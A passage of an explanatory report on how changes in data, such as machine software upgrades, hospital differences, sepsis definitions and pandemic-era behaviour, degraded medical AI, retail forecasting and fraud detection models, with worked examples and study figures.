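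Kheiron then used some of the local data to set a higher threshold of 0.2938, and this exposed a second problem. Mia's call-back rate jumped on four of the service's five X-ray machines, on a different date for each. The image files showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine did not get the upgrade during the study.

| Monthly call-back rate | Before upgrade | After upgrade |
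|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

This is strong evidence that the upgrade caused the change. Mia itself stayed the same, and the human readers' results hardly moved. A change in the women attending could explain a jump on one machine, but it is very unlikely to have coincided with four separate upgrades. Any claim about which feature of the upgrade was responsible is conjecture, because version 1.8 included several enhancements that may have altered the images.

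An upgrade can do this without making the program any worse at ranking patients. Suppose that it turns every score s into a higher score g(s) but keeps the scores in the same order. The AUC does not change, since it depends only on the order. The share of women above a fixed threshold t, however, rises from P(s ≥ t) to P(g(s) ≥ t). Moving the threshold from t to g(t) restores the old rate. Kheiron did something similar by setting separate thresholds of 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for those from after it. On the 45,444 screenings that had played no part in setting the thresholds, the results were:

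| Reader | Women called back | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 48.3% | 98.3% | 1.4% |
| Mia, new thresholds | 13.0% | 91.4% | 4.7% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 86.1% | 10.7% |

These sensitivities are based only on cancers that the screening service had found. With the new thresholds, Mia would have called back about 16,000 fewer women but missed 21 more of the 303 cancers. It would still have called back more than twice as many women as the first human reader.

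Mia's maker, Kheiron, had reason to expect the program to work on different machines. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader* covers 275,900 mammograms from four manufacturers. Hologic's images emphasise sharp features most, and Siemens's are the softest. Sharma and Ng (2023) concluded there that such software has potential across different equipment and countries, though Ng had a Kheiron address. The Scottish AUC fits this conclusion, but a clinic also needs a threshold that suits its own machines, and that threshold can go out of date overnight.

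### Breast screening results from 2026

Google had a similar problem in London. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's mammography program on the records of 115,973 women from five UK screening services. The program detected more cancers than the first human reader, with a sensitivity of 54.1% against 43.7%. Both figures are low because the count includes cancers found up to 39 months later. The team then ran the program at 12 sites belonging to two of the services, without letting it influence patients' care.

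The team had set the thresholds using images from about 2016, and the silent run began in late 2023. In the first two weeks or so, the program would have called back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers called back 3.8% and 5.3%. The team raised the thresholds to try to bring the program's rate within two percentage points of the human readers' rate. At the first service, the program then called back 6.7% against the humans' 4.7%, which just met the target. At the second, it called back 10% against 4.7%, so one adjustment was not enough. Here too, the program still ranked cases well, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the older records and the silent run.

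The X-ray machine is a likely contributor. In the older records, Google's program called back 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, the model in the Scottish study, and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor, the Lorad Selenia. Mia, another company's program, had also flagged too many women on the Selenia Dimensions after being calibrated on the Lorad Selenia. For London, though, the machine's effect is only inferred, because other things changed as well. Kelly and colleagues mention that human readers had become better at avoiding false alarms and that the mix of cases differed.

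In Switzerland, the error was in the opposite direction. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI, a commercial program that scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, on 22,673 stored mammograms from three models of machine. They first chose the single threshold that gave the best combination of sensitivity and specificity overall, and then the best threshold for each machine model.

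| Machine | Median score | Sensitivity, common threshold of 23 | Sensitivity, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 90.5% | 87.8% (threshold 37) |
| GE | 8 | 90.5% | 90.5% (threshold 30) |
| Philips | 3 | 65.7% | 77.1% (threshold 16) |

With the common threshold, the program missed 12 of the 35 cancers in the Philips images. Scores on the Philips machine remained about 10 points lower on average after the team adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. An executive of the program's maker, iCAD, told the team that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. A shortage of Philips training images is therefore a plausible cause, but nobody tested this by retraining the program with more of them.

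Blum and colleagues suggest that clinics may have to stop using such software on certain machines. The case for this is weaker than the case for separate thresholds. The measured sensitivity of 77.1% is based on 35 cancers, so the true value could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. An even lower threshold would also have caught more cancers, but with more false alarms. The results may somewhat overstate performance on all three machines, because the team chose the thresholds on the same mammograms that they used to measure performance.

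Too many call-backs are easier to notice than too many missed cancers. The London team spotted the excess call-backs within weeks because they could compare the program with human readers. If the program and the human readers all miss a cancer, it may stay hidden until the woman develops symptoms or comes to her next screening, which in the UK is three years later.

Mia and ProFound AI carry the CE mark, which indicates that a product complies with European rules. Google's eye program also had the mark when it was introduced in Thailand, but the mark did not guarantee that a program would suit a particular clinic. There is little evidence comparing licensed retinal programs with one another. Eyes On Eyecare's *Study demonstrates accuracy of new platform for comparing AI-based DR screening systems* (2026) reports that most evaluations have tested a single system on a single dataset, which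 makes it hard to tell whether poor results come from a weak product or an unusual set of patients. It describes a large study comparing several licensed systems to help fill that gap.

### How a hospital becomes a predictor

A new threshold helps much less if the program relies on a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied this possibility in a simulated screening task, before any deployment, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. They trained neural networks to find pneumonia and tested them on X-rays from the same hospitals and from others. A preprint of the same work, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), reports that most parts of an X-ray contained features that revealed where it came from.

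If pneumonia is more common in one hospital's X-rays than in another's, a program can use the hospital to help predict the disease. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 training images, and 30% of A's images and 2% of B's are from patients with pneumonia. A program that recognises the hospital and ignores the lungs can give every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one. Its AUC would be 0.76, because A supplies 300 of the 320 images with pneumonia but only 700 of the 1,680 without it.

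Training will usually produce a program that uses both the lungs and the hospital. If pneumonia looks the same in both places, the best possible prediction is

odds of pneumonia = L × odds of pneumonia at that hospital

where L is how many times likelier this appearance of the lungs is with pneumonia than without. The odds before anyone looks at the lungs are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, at A and 0.02/0.98, or 0.02, at B. For a patient whose lungs give L = 3, the program should report a 56% chance of pneumonia at A and 6% at B. Both answers are right for patients of those hospitals. A test on held-out images from A and B would reward the program for using the hospital, so it would not reveal the shortcut.

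Suppose the program is then used at hospital C, where 2% of patients have pneumonia but the X-rays resemble A's. It gives the same patient a 56% chance of pneumonia instead of 6%. If C's images resemble neither hospital's, the training data don't determine how the program will treat the missing marker, so its scores could be too high or too low. A new threshold might compensate for scores that are all too high, but it can't restore the program's former AUC. Every patient at C has the same marker, so it no longer helps separate the sick from the well. The AUC of the program that ignored the lungs would drop from 0.76 to 0.5.

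Training and using a program at a single hospital does not fully remove the risk. Zech and colleagues point out in their preprint that a hospital may use one scanner for patients in intensive care and another for outpatients, who are less likely to be seriously ill. A program could then learn to recognise the scanner. If the hospital later moved the scanners, the program might overestimate the risk of serious illness for outpatients and underestimate it for patients in intensive care. Developers often shrink X-rays to as little as 224 by 224 pixels, which could blur small signs of disease while preserving broad differences between scanners.

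### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported programs that could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined which image features influenced the results of such programs. They found that the programs relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed on images from new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues blamed the way developers had obtained their training data, which they said created a nearly ideal scenario for learning such shortcuts.

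The problem is most extreme when all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another. In the example above, the pneumonia rate would be 100% at A and 0% at B. A program could then reach a perfect AUC of 1 just by telling the sources apart. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) warns that separate sourcing makes such confounding very likely, especially if a program's accuracy on its own data seems unrealistically high. It cites a program for CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on another dataset.

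*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a dataset directly for shortcuts, using programs designed to detect a single irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these programs can separate the COVID-19 images from the rest with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the property is a potential shortcut. COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists assembled, had shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while three datasets assembled by medical professionals had neither.

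Like the pneumonia experiments, these studies used stored images before deployment, so they do not show that a shortcut harmed a patient. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that external validation alone cannot ensure that a program relies on signs of disease. The same shortcut may work on an outside dataset that also takes its sick and healthy patients from different places. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives patient positioning and text printed on the image as examples of shortcuts, and notes that adding more data does not necessarily remove them. More images from the same two sources would only train the program further to tell the sources apart.

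## A sepsis warning score that performed worse than its maker reported

A patient's electronic record may reveal what the doctors already suspect. This matters for the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used to warn staff about sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment reduces deaths, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it is developing. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the program had missed two-thirds of the cases at their hospital.

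### From a patient's record to an alert

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to hospitals, and the model takes its inputs from those records. They hold such things as vital signs, laboratory results and medications, and the first version of the model counts antibiotics among its inputs. That version is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input x by a fitted coefficient b, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 100:

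score = 100 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_k x_k))

The regression is "penalised", meaning that training adds a penalty for large coefficients to the average loss, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations, none of which was Michigan.

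The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. In Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan hospital's clinical AI committee, says the score reflects the percent chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches it. Michigan chose 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. A threshold this low makes false alarms inevitable even if the scores are accurate, because about 94 of every 100 patients with a score of exactly 6 should go the next six hours without developing sepsis.

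### The Michigan validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores of 27,697 adults over 38,455 stays at Michigan's academic hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met either the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or a second set of criteria, which required a relevant diagnosis code plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

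The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan's threshold of 6, the stays divided as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model's sensitivity was therefore 33%. It triggered alerts in 18% of stays, and 12% of those stays involved sepsis, so clinicians who responded only to each patient's first alert would have evaluated about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they had chosen patients at random, they would have evaluated about 15.

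Many correct alerts would not have changed a patient's care. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. That is one in every 38 patients flagged, including those without sepsis.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which covers five of Epic's prediction models, concludes that AUCs in outside studies varied widely and were lower than Epic's own, as they were at Michigan.

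### Different patients

A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), provides the best evidence that the model's performance depends on the hospital. The researchers ran the original model in the background at four US health systems, with the same sepsis definition and timing rules at each. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so a change of hospital can make a difference as large as the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

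Differences between hospitals' patients are a likely reason for the model's worse performance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several health conditions at once. Hospitals with more sepsis also tend to have sicker patients overall. Even those without sepsis may have a fast pulse or failing kidneys, which makes them harder to tell apart from patients with sepsis. The prevalence of sepsis cannot explain the difference by itself, because it does not affect the AUC.

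*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern within a single health system, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The researchers tested how well the second version of Epic's model predicted sepsis within eight hours. The AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

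A different mix of patients is a distribution shift, mainly a covariate shift. In the four-system comparison, performance varied by hospital, but hospitals also differ in how their staff order tests and record results. The claim that patient differences account for part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's is an inference, since neither study tested the model on the patients Epic had used.

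### A different definition of sepsis

Epic and the Michigan researchers also disagreed about which patients had sepsis. Singh, an author of the 2021 validation, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used all cases billed as sepsis. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so billing codes don't reliably show who was ill. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

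Dutta and colleagues measured how much a definition can matter by checking one set of scores against three of them:

| Definition | Main purpose | Cases among 198,494 hospital visits | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |

With the same patients and model, the AUC varied by 0.09 depending on the definition of sepsis. These results are for the second version, so they do not establish how much the definition contributed to the original model's lower AUC at Michigan. In one study that defined cases by diagnosis codes, however, the original model had an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's reported range.

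Whether this is distribution shift depends on where the definitions differ. If two hospitals bill the same illness differently, the correct label for the same record changes between them, which is concept shift. But predicting billing codes was Epic's design decision. If the codes were also a poor guide to sepsis in the three original organisations, the model would have done worse there too when checked against a clinical definition.

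### Which scores count

A patient receives hundreds of scores during a long stay, so researchers have to decide which to count. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tried three cut-off times on 77,582 stays at Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They gave each stay the patient's highest score up to the cut-off and used the hospital's threshold of 6.

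| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order suggesting that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The excellent result in the first row includes scores calculated after patients had met the criteria. Patients with sepsis also stayed in hospital for a median of 268 hours, compared with 86 hours for the others. At one score every 20 minutes, that is about 800 scores compared with 260, so patients with sepsis had many more chances to get a high score.

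The model, the hospital and the definition of sepsis are the same in every row, so these differences are not due to distribution shift. Timing can change the AUC by more than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, but these results do not show how much of that gap it caused, because Kamran and colleagues did not repeat Epic's test with different cut-offs.

### Inputs that reflect clinicians' suspicions

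For the last row of the table, Kamran and colleagues looked for orders of antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures (tests for bacteria in the blood) or lactate measurements (a blood test used in assessing sepsis). In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had placed at least one such order before the patient met the criteria. A score that rises after such an order may only reflect what the clinician already thinks.

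The score's formula shows how this could happen. Suppose, for illustration, that the coefficient for antibiotics is 1.1. Since e^1.1 is about 3, giving the patient antibiotics triples the model's estimated odds of sepsis. A patient with a score of 3 jumps to 8.5, crossing the alert threshold of 6, even though their physical condition has not changed. The doctor then gets an alert for a possible infection they are already treating.

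Antibiotics are thus a shortcut that helps predict sepsis in old records, but they can't provide early warning if doctors give them only after suspecting an infection. Epic's choice of onset time added to the problem. Singh said Epic had set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, so the model was built to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when.

Kamran and colleagues' results support this explanation, but the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 overstates its effect because cutting the record short at the first order also leaves the model with less information. To separate the two effects, they built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the loss of later information affected both models equally, it would account for 0.09 of the 0.15 fall in the Epic model's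 AUC, and reliance on clinicians' actions would account for the remaining 0.06.

The score could still be useful for some patients despite an AUC of 0.47. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours, so they had few scores from before the cut-off. Patients without sepsis often had more time to reach a high score. This difference could help explain why the AUC was slightly worse than chance.

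Other researchers reached a similar conclusion about timing. They said the model appeared to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis", according to *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic replied that its model had been the most accurate of the scoring systems the researchers compared.

The model's reliance on clinicians' actions is not distribution shift either. Doctors in Epic's three organisations presumably also gave antibiotics to patients they thought were infected, so the same shortcut would have worked there and been just as unhelpful. But this reliance does make the model vulnerable to later shifts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) warns that new standard sets of orders, or changes in when clinicians place them, can heavily affect a model's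 output.

### Alerts in the first months of COVID-19

The pandemic changed the patients in many hospitals within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted how many patients at four health systems reached a score of 6 each day. They compared the week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it:

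| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many healthier patients were missing. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. Cancellations could explain part of the rise from 9% to 21%, but not the 410 additional alerts. Those must have come from new patients who were sicker than the ones they replaced, or from higher scores among the usual kinds of patients.

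Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts. The hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson and colleagues, who include Singh, called the alerts spurious and blamed changes in the patients. They wrote that these changes had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that would have suggested a bacterial infection in 2019 was now more likely to come from a virus. If the model's task is to detect bacterial sepsis, the altered relationship is concept shift, while the larger number of feverish patients is covariate shift.

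The number of alerts shows that the model's output changed when the patient population changed. Wong and colleagues did not check which of the extra alerts were correct, so it is only an inference that the model became less accurate. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work that offers some evidence against this. In that work, the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in the number of alerts.

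Michigan's decision to pause the alerts can be defended even if the model was as accurate as before. Severe COVID-19 can cause organ failure, so some alerts may have identified patients in real danger. But Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had designed many of their responses for bacterial sepsis, and these might not suit a patient with COVID-19. Nurses also had limited time to answer alerts. The hospital resumed the original model's alerts before it introduced the second version in 2024.

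### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 validation. In a statement that Jercich quotes, it said the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration without the tuning a hospital should do first. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give doctors and ward nurses fewer false alarms. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

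The point about thresholds is only a partial answer. Michigan used a threshold of 6 for its alerts, which was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than the 67% of cases that the model already missed. Changing the threshold also cannot raise the AUC of 0.63.

The 183 patients are a better argument for the model, since prompt treatment might have saved some of them. Whether finding them justifies flagging nearly 7,000 patients depends on how quickly staff can check an alert and how many other warnings they already get. A before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues reported 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis after an alert based on the model was introduced. Dutta and colleagues caution that the study identified cases from billing codes, and that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record more mild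 cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alert had no effect.

Epic also rejected the complaint that its model was secret. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the company as saying that its customer website had accuracy figures and information about the model's training. That helps hospitals that already have Epic's software, but not outside researchers.

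### The version trained on each hospital's data

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the single weighted sum with many decision trees, each added to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It predicts sepsis as defined by the clinical criteria of Sepsis-3 instead of by billing codes. Hospitals can also adjust it to their own past patients before using it, which directly addresses differences in patients between hospitals. It still uses medication as an input.

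Currey and Tarabichi (2025) carried out an early independent evaluation in the emergency department of a hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients. According to Dutta and colleagues, the new version had an AUC of 0.90 in that evaluation, and the original had 0.77. Wong and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Currey and Tarabichi, then studied 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own data. To compare the systems, they set each one's threshold to give a sensitivity of 60%.

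| Health system | AUC | AUC before clinicians acted | Threshold | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site. Its AUC also fell only slightly when the researchers excluded scores from after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, so it can identify many patients before clinicians place any of these orders. But even after tuning, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

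These results are not enough to determine how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because the type of model and the definition of sepsis it predicts also changed. All four health systems had tuned the model, so there was no untuned copy for comparison. The study also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the score for them. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

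False alarms remain common. At a sensitivity of 60%, clinicians would evaluate four to eight patients for each true case, depending on the health system. They would face more false alarms if they responded to every high score to find patients who will develop sepsis soon. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies evaluate only one result per patient. When Wong and colleagues treated each score as a separate prediction of sepsis within the next four hours, there were 24 to 69 alerts for each correct one.

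They acknowledge another weakness in their study. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians order cultures and give antibiotics. An alert could prompt a clinician to do both, which would help the patient meet the definition of sepsis and make the model appear to have predicted it. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version was introduced, which suggests the effect was small.

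Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They trained the new version on about 250,000 visits from early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 visits from March to August 2024. The overall AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, but 68% of the visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home, most of whom were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among people admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model flagged 21% of all visits and caught 82% of the cases. Clinicians would have had to evaluate about nine flagged patients to find each case.

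The results on clinicians' suspicions were mixed. Counting only scores from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUC for Sepsis-3, but counting only those from before the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. The new version therefore depends less on clinicians' actions than the original seemed to, but it may still depend on them somewhat.

Neither 2026 study measured whether the new version saved lives. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

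## Forecasts overtaken by changed behaviour

COVID-19 multiplied sepsis alerts within weeks, and disrupted models used by shops and banks that same spring. A fixed model f relies on relationships found in old data, but the distribution of the data it receives in use, Q_t, depends on the date t. Q_t can change within days, as it did when lockdowns began. It can also drift, so that the model's error, err(f, Q_t), rises too slowly for anyone to notice at first. People can also change Q_t by acting on the model's predictions.

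### Empty shelves at Instacart

Instacart is a North American company whose workers, called shoppers, collect groceries from ordinary stores and deliver them. It does not reserve stock, so it uses a learned model to estimate the chance that a shopper will find a given item in a given store. The inputs include the time, the day of the week and details of the item. The model is trained on shoppers' records of whether they found each item. The app hides items that are unlikely to be in stock and suggests that customers choose a replacement for doubtful ones.

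Instacart's predictions started to go wrong in mid-March 2020. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the company's measure of how many items shoppers found fell from 93% to 61%. Customers who had bought toilet paper occasionally were now clearing the shelves of it, along with wipes, hand sanitizer, eggs and cheese. VentureBeat's *How Instacart remade its systems*, which draws on an interview with the company's chief technology officer, reports a similar drop of nearly 30% in ordered items found, but dates it to the beginning of March.

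This was largely concept shift, meaning that the right answer for the same input had changed. A store that probably had toilet paper in stock at a given hour on a Tuesday in February was probably sold out at the same hour on a Tuesday in March.

The metric may overstate how much worse the model became, because shoppers can find fewer items even when every predicted probability is accurate. Suppose the app lists any item with at least a 60% chance of being in the store. If 90% of orders are for items with a 95% chance and 10% are for items with a 65% chance, shoppers find 92% of what customers order. If panic buying then splits orders equally between the two kinds, they find 80%. The model did get worse, though. Instacart later wrote in a blog post that the gap between predicted availability and what shoppers found had grown because its model had trouble keeping up with changing stocks.

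Instacart's engineers retrained the model on a shorter stretch of history. VentureBeat says they cut it from 30 days to one week, and in some cases to three days, while Vanian says they went from several weeks to at most ten days. A simple average shows what they gained and gave up. Suppose that an item's availability fell from 95% to 50% a week ago. An average over the past 30 days contains 23 old days and 7 new ones, so it gives

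(23 × 95% + 7 × 50%) / 30 = 84.5%

An average over the past seven days gives the correct 50% but uses less than a quarter of the data. If shoppers look for the item ten times a day, the standard deviation of the seven-day estimate is √(0.25/70), or about 6 percentage points. With three days of data, it is about 9 points. Sharath Rao, Instacart's machine learning director, described the choice as a trade-off between data volume and freshness.

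Instacart also ran the model every hour instead of every two or three, adjusted its training settings and let retailers limit how many of an item each customer could buy. The app hid items whose predicted probability of being in stock fell below a threshold, which Instacart could change without retraining the model and set separately for each retailer, location and product category. With a higher threshold, shoppers find more of what customers order, but the app hides more items that are in stock. The company said that adjusting the threshold let it respond to a crisis while the model was still gathering enough observations to adapt.

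By early June the metric had recovered to about 85%. There is strong reason to link the fall to outdated training data, since Instacart had both the predictions and the outcomes. It is less clear how much of the recovery came from retraining, because the company made several changes at once and the stores' stocks were changing too.

### Retail forecasts

Other retailers needed to predict demand, which is harder to check because a shop records only what it sells. If 300 customers want a pack of flour and the shop has 100, it records 100 sales. A model trained on those sales would underestimate demand by two-thirds just when the shop most needed to reorder. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) suggests estimating the missing demand from recent sales rates and a model of how customers choose between products.

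They also describe how relationships learned from pre-pandemic data could mislead a retailer. Before the pandemic, online grocery customers were mostly city dwellers at ease with technology, so a model trained on their orders would not predict those of the wider public that joined them. Supermarket customers began to visit less often and buy more each time. A program for planning promotions could attribute the larger baskets to whatever promotion was running and recommend repeating it. These examples explain how a model could fail, but they do not measure failures in use.

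The old data was still useful, because many models need a lot of data and some habits survived, such as buying buns with hot dogs. Adulyasak and colleagues recommend dividing a retailer's history into the time before the pandemic, the weeks of panic buying and the steadier period that followed. Analysts then add different amounts of data from the earlier periods to the recent data and keep the mixture that predicts best. This lets a model reflect lasting habits without treating a brief rush for hand sanitizer as normal.

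At the clothing company Stitch Fix, a recommendation program suggests clothes to human stylists, who decide what to send each customer. Pressman (2020), in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*, reported that sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar clothes had risen 350% in the previous quarter. The program had not caught up with the change in taste, so the stylists had to rely more on their own judgement. Their corrections may have protected sales, but they also make the program's errors harder to count from outside.

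*The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) compares forecasts made 24 hours ahead with actual demand. In New York and Florida, the errors were significantly larger after the pandemic began than in January 2020. In California, however, the average error was smaller in early 2020 than in early 2019, so the disruption did not make every forecast worse. Forecasters can also work without machine learning, so this case shows how changed behaviour affects forecasts in general.

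### Fraud detection when everyone's spending changes

A program that detects card fraud looks for payments unlike the customer's usual ones. Under lockdown, people who had always shopped in person bought groceries and medicine online, often in unusually large amounts. Visa warned card issuers that almost all spending was now out of pattern, so the proportion of false alarms would inevitably jump.

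A small increase in the share of genuine payments that look suspicious can greatly reduce the share of fraud alarms that are correct. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent and a program flags 80 of them. If it also flags 1% of the genuine payments, it raises 999 false alarms, and about one alarm in 13 is correct. If it still flags 80 frauds but flags 5% of the genuine payments, it raises 4,995 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 63 is correct.

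American Express expected to finish rolling out a new fraud model, Gen X, in March 2020, according to Tech Brew's *Amex’s Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021). The model combined more than 1,000 decision trees, each of which applies a series of checks to a payment, such as whether the customer has used that store in the past six months. Together the trees produce a probability of fraud, and the company declines the payment if the probability exceeds a threshold. When the pandemic began, the team overhauled the model instead of completing the rollout, because assumptions drawn from earlier data no longer made sense.

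In the meantime, staff wrote manual overrides for kinds of payments that the older model would probably have flagged. Testing a new idea took up to a month because the team could not get enough capacity from its cloud provider. Gen X went live for 10% of cardholders in November and reached all 112 million cards in January 2021. American Express did not publish error rates for either model, so its account shows that it took an expensive precaution but gives weaker evidence that the older model failed.

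Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software, reported that its own models needed no adjustment, produced a stable number of alerts and caught as much fraud as before. It explained that the models had already been exposed to shopping peaks such as Black Friday, and that a large grocery bill is normal for some customers even if it is new for others. This is plausible, and a reason not to assume that every model broke. But Feedzai was defending its product, and the number of alerts could have stayed stable even if the models were flagging different payments. Customers may also take weeks to dispute a payment, so recent fraud counts can be incomplete.

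The clearest measurements come from a test on real payments in *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a program called LightGBM on a major French bank's payment records from 2018 and 2019, then tested it on held-out payments from the same period and on payments from 2020 and 2021. LightGBM uses the same kind of error-correcting decision trees as American Express's model and the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model. The researchers also tested ECOD, which learns only what genuine payments look like and flags unusual ones.

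| | Country A, 2018–19 | Country A, 2020–21 | Country B, 2018–19 | Country B, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, AUC | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| LightGBM, share of frauds caught | 22% | 0.7% | 17% | 0.5% |
| ECOD, AUC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

For the second row, the researchers set the threshold so that the number of alarms equalled the number of frauds. This makes the share of frauds caught equal to the share of alarms that are correct. In country A, about one LightGBM alarm in five was correct on the older data and fewer than one in a hundred on the newer data.

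ECOD's accuracy fell less, but only because it was already low. A program trained only on genuine payments does not need examples of new kinds of fraud, but it does need genuine payments to stay the same, and in 2020 they changed. Thimonier and colleagues conclude that a bank should retrain LightGBM on recent data when it suspects a shift, since LightGBM still had the higher AUC in both countries.

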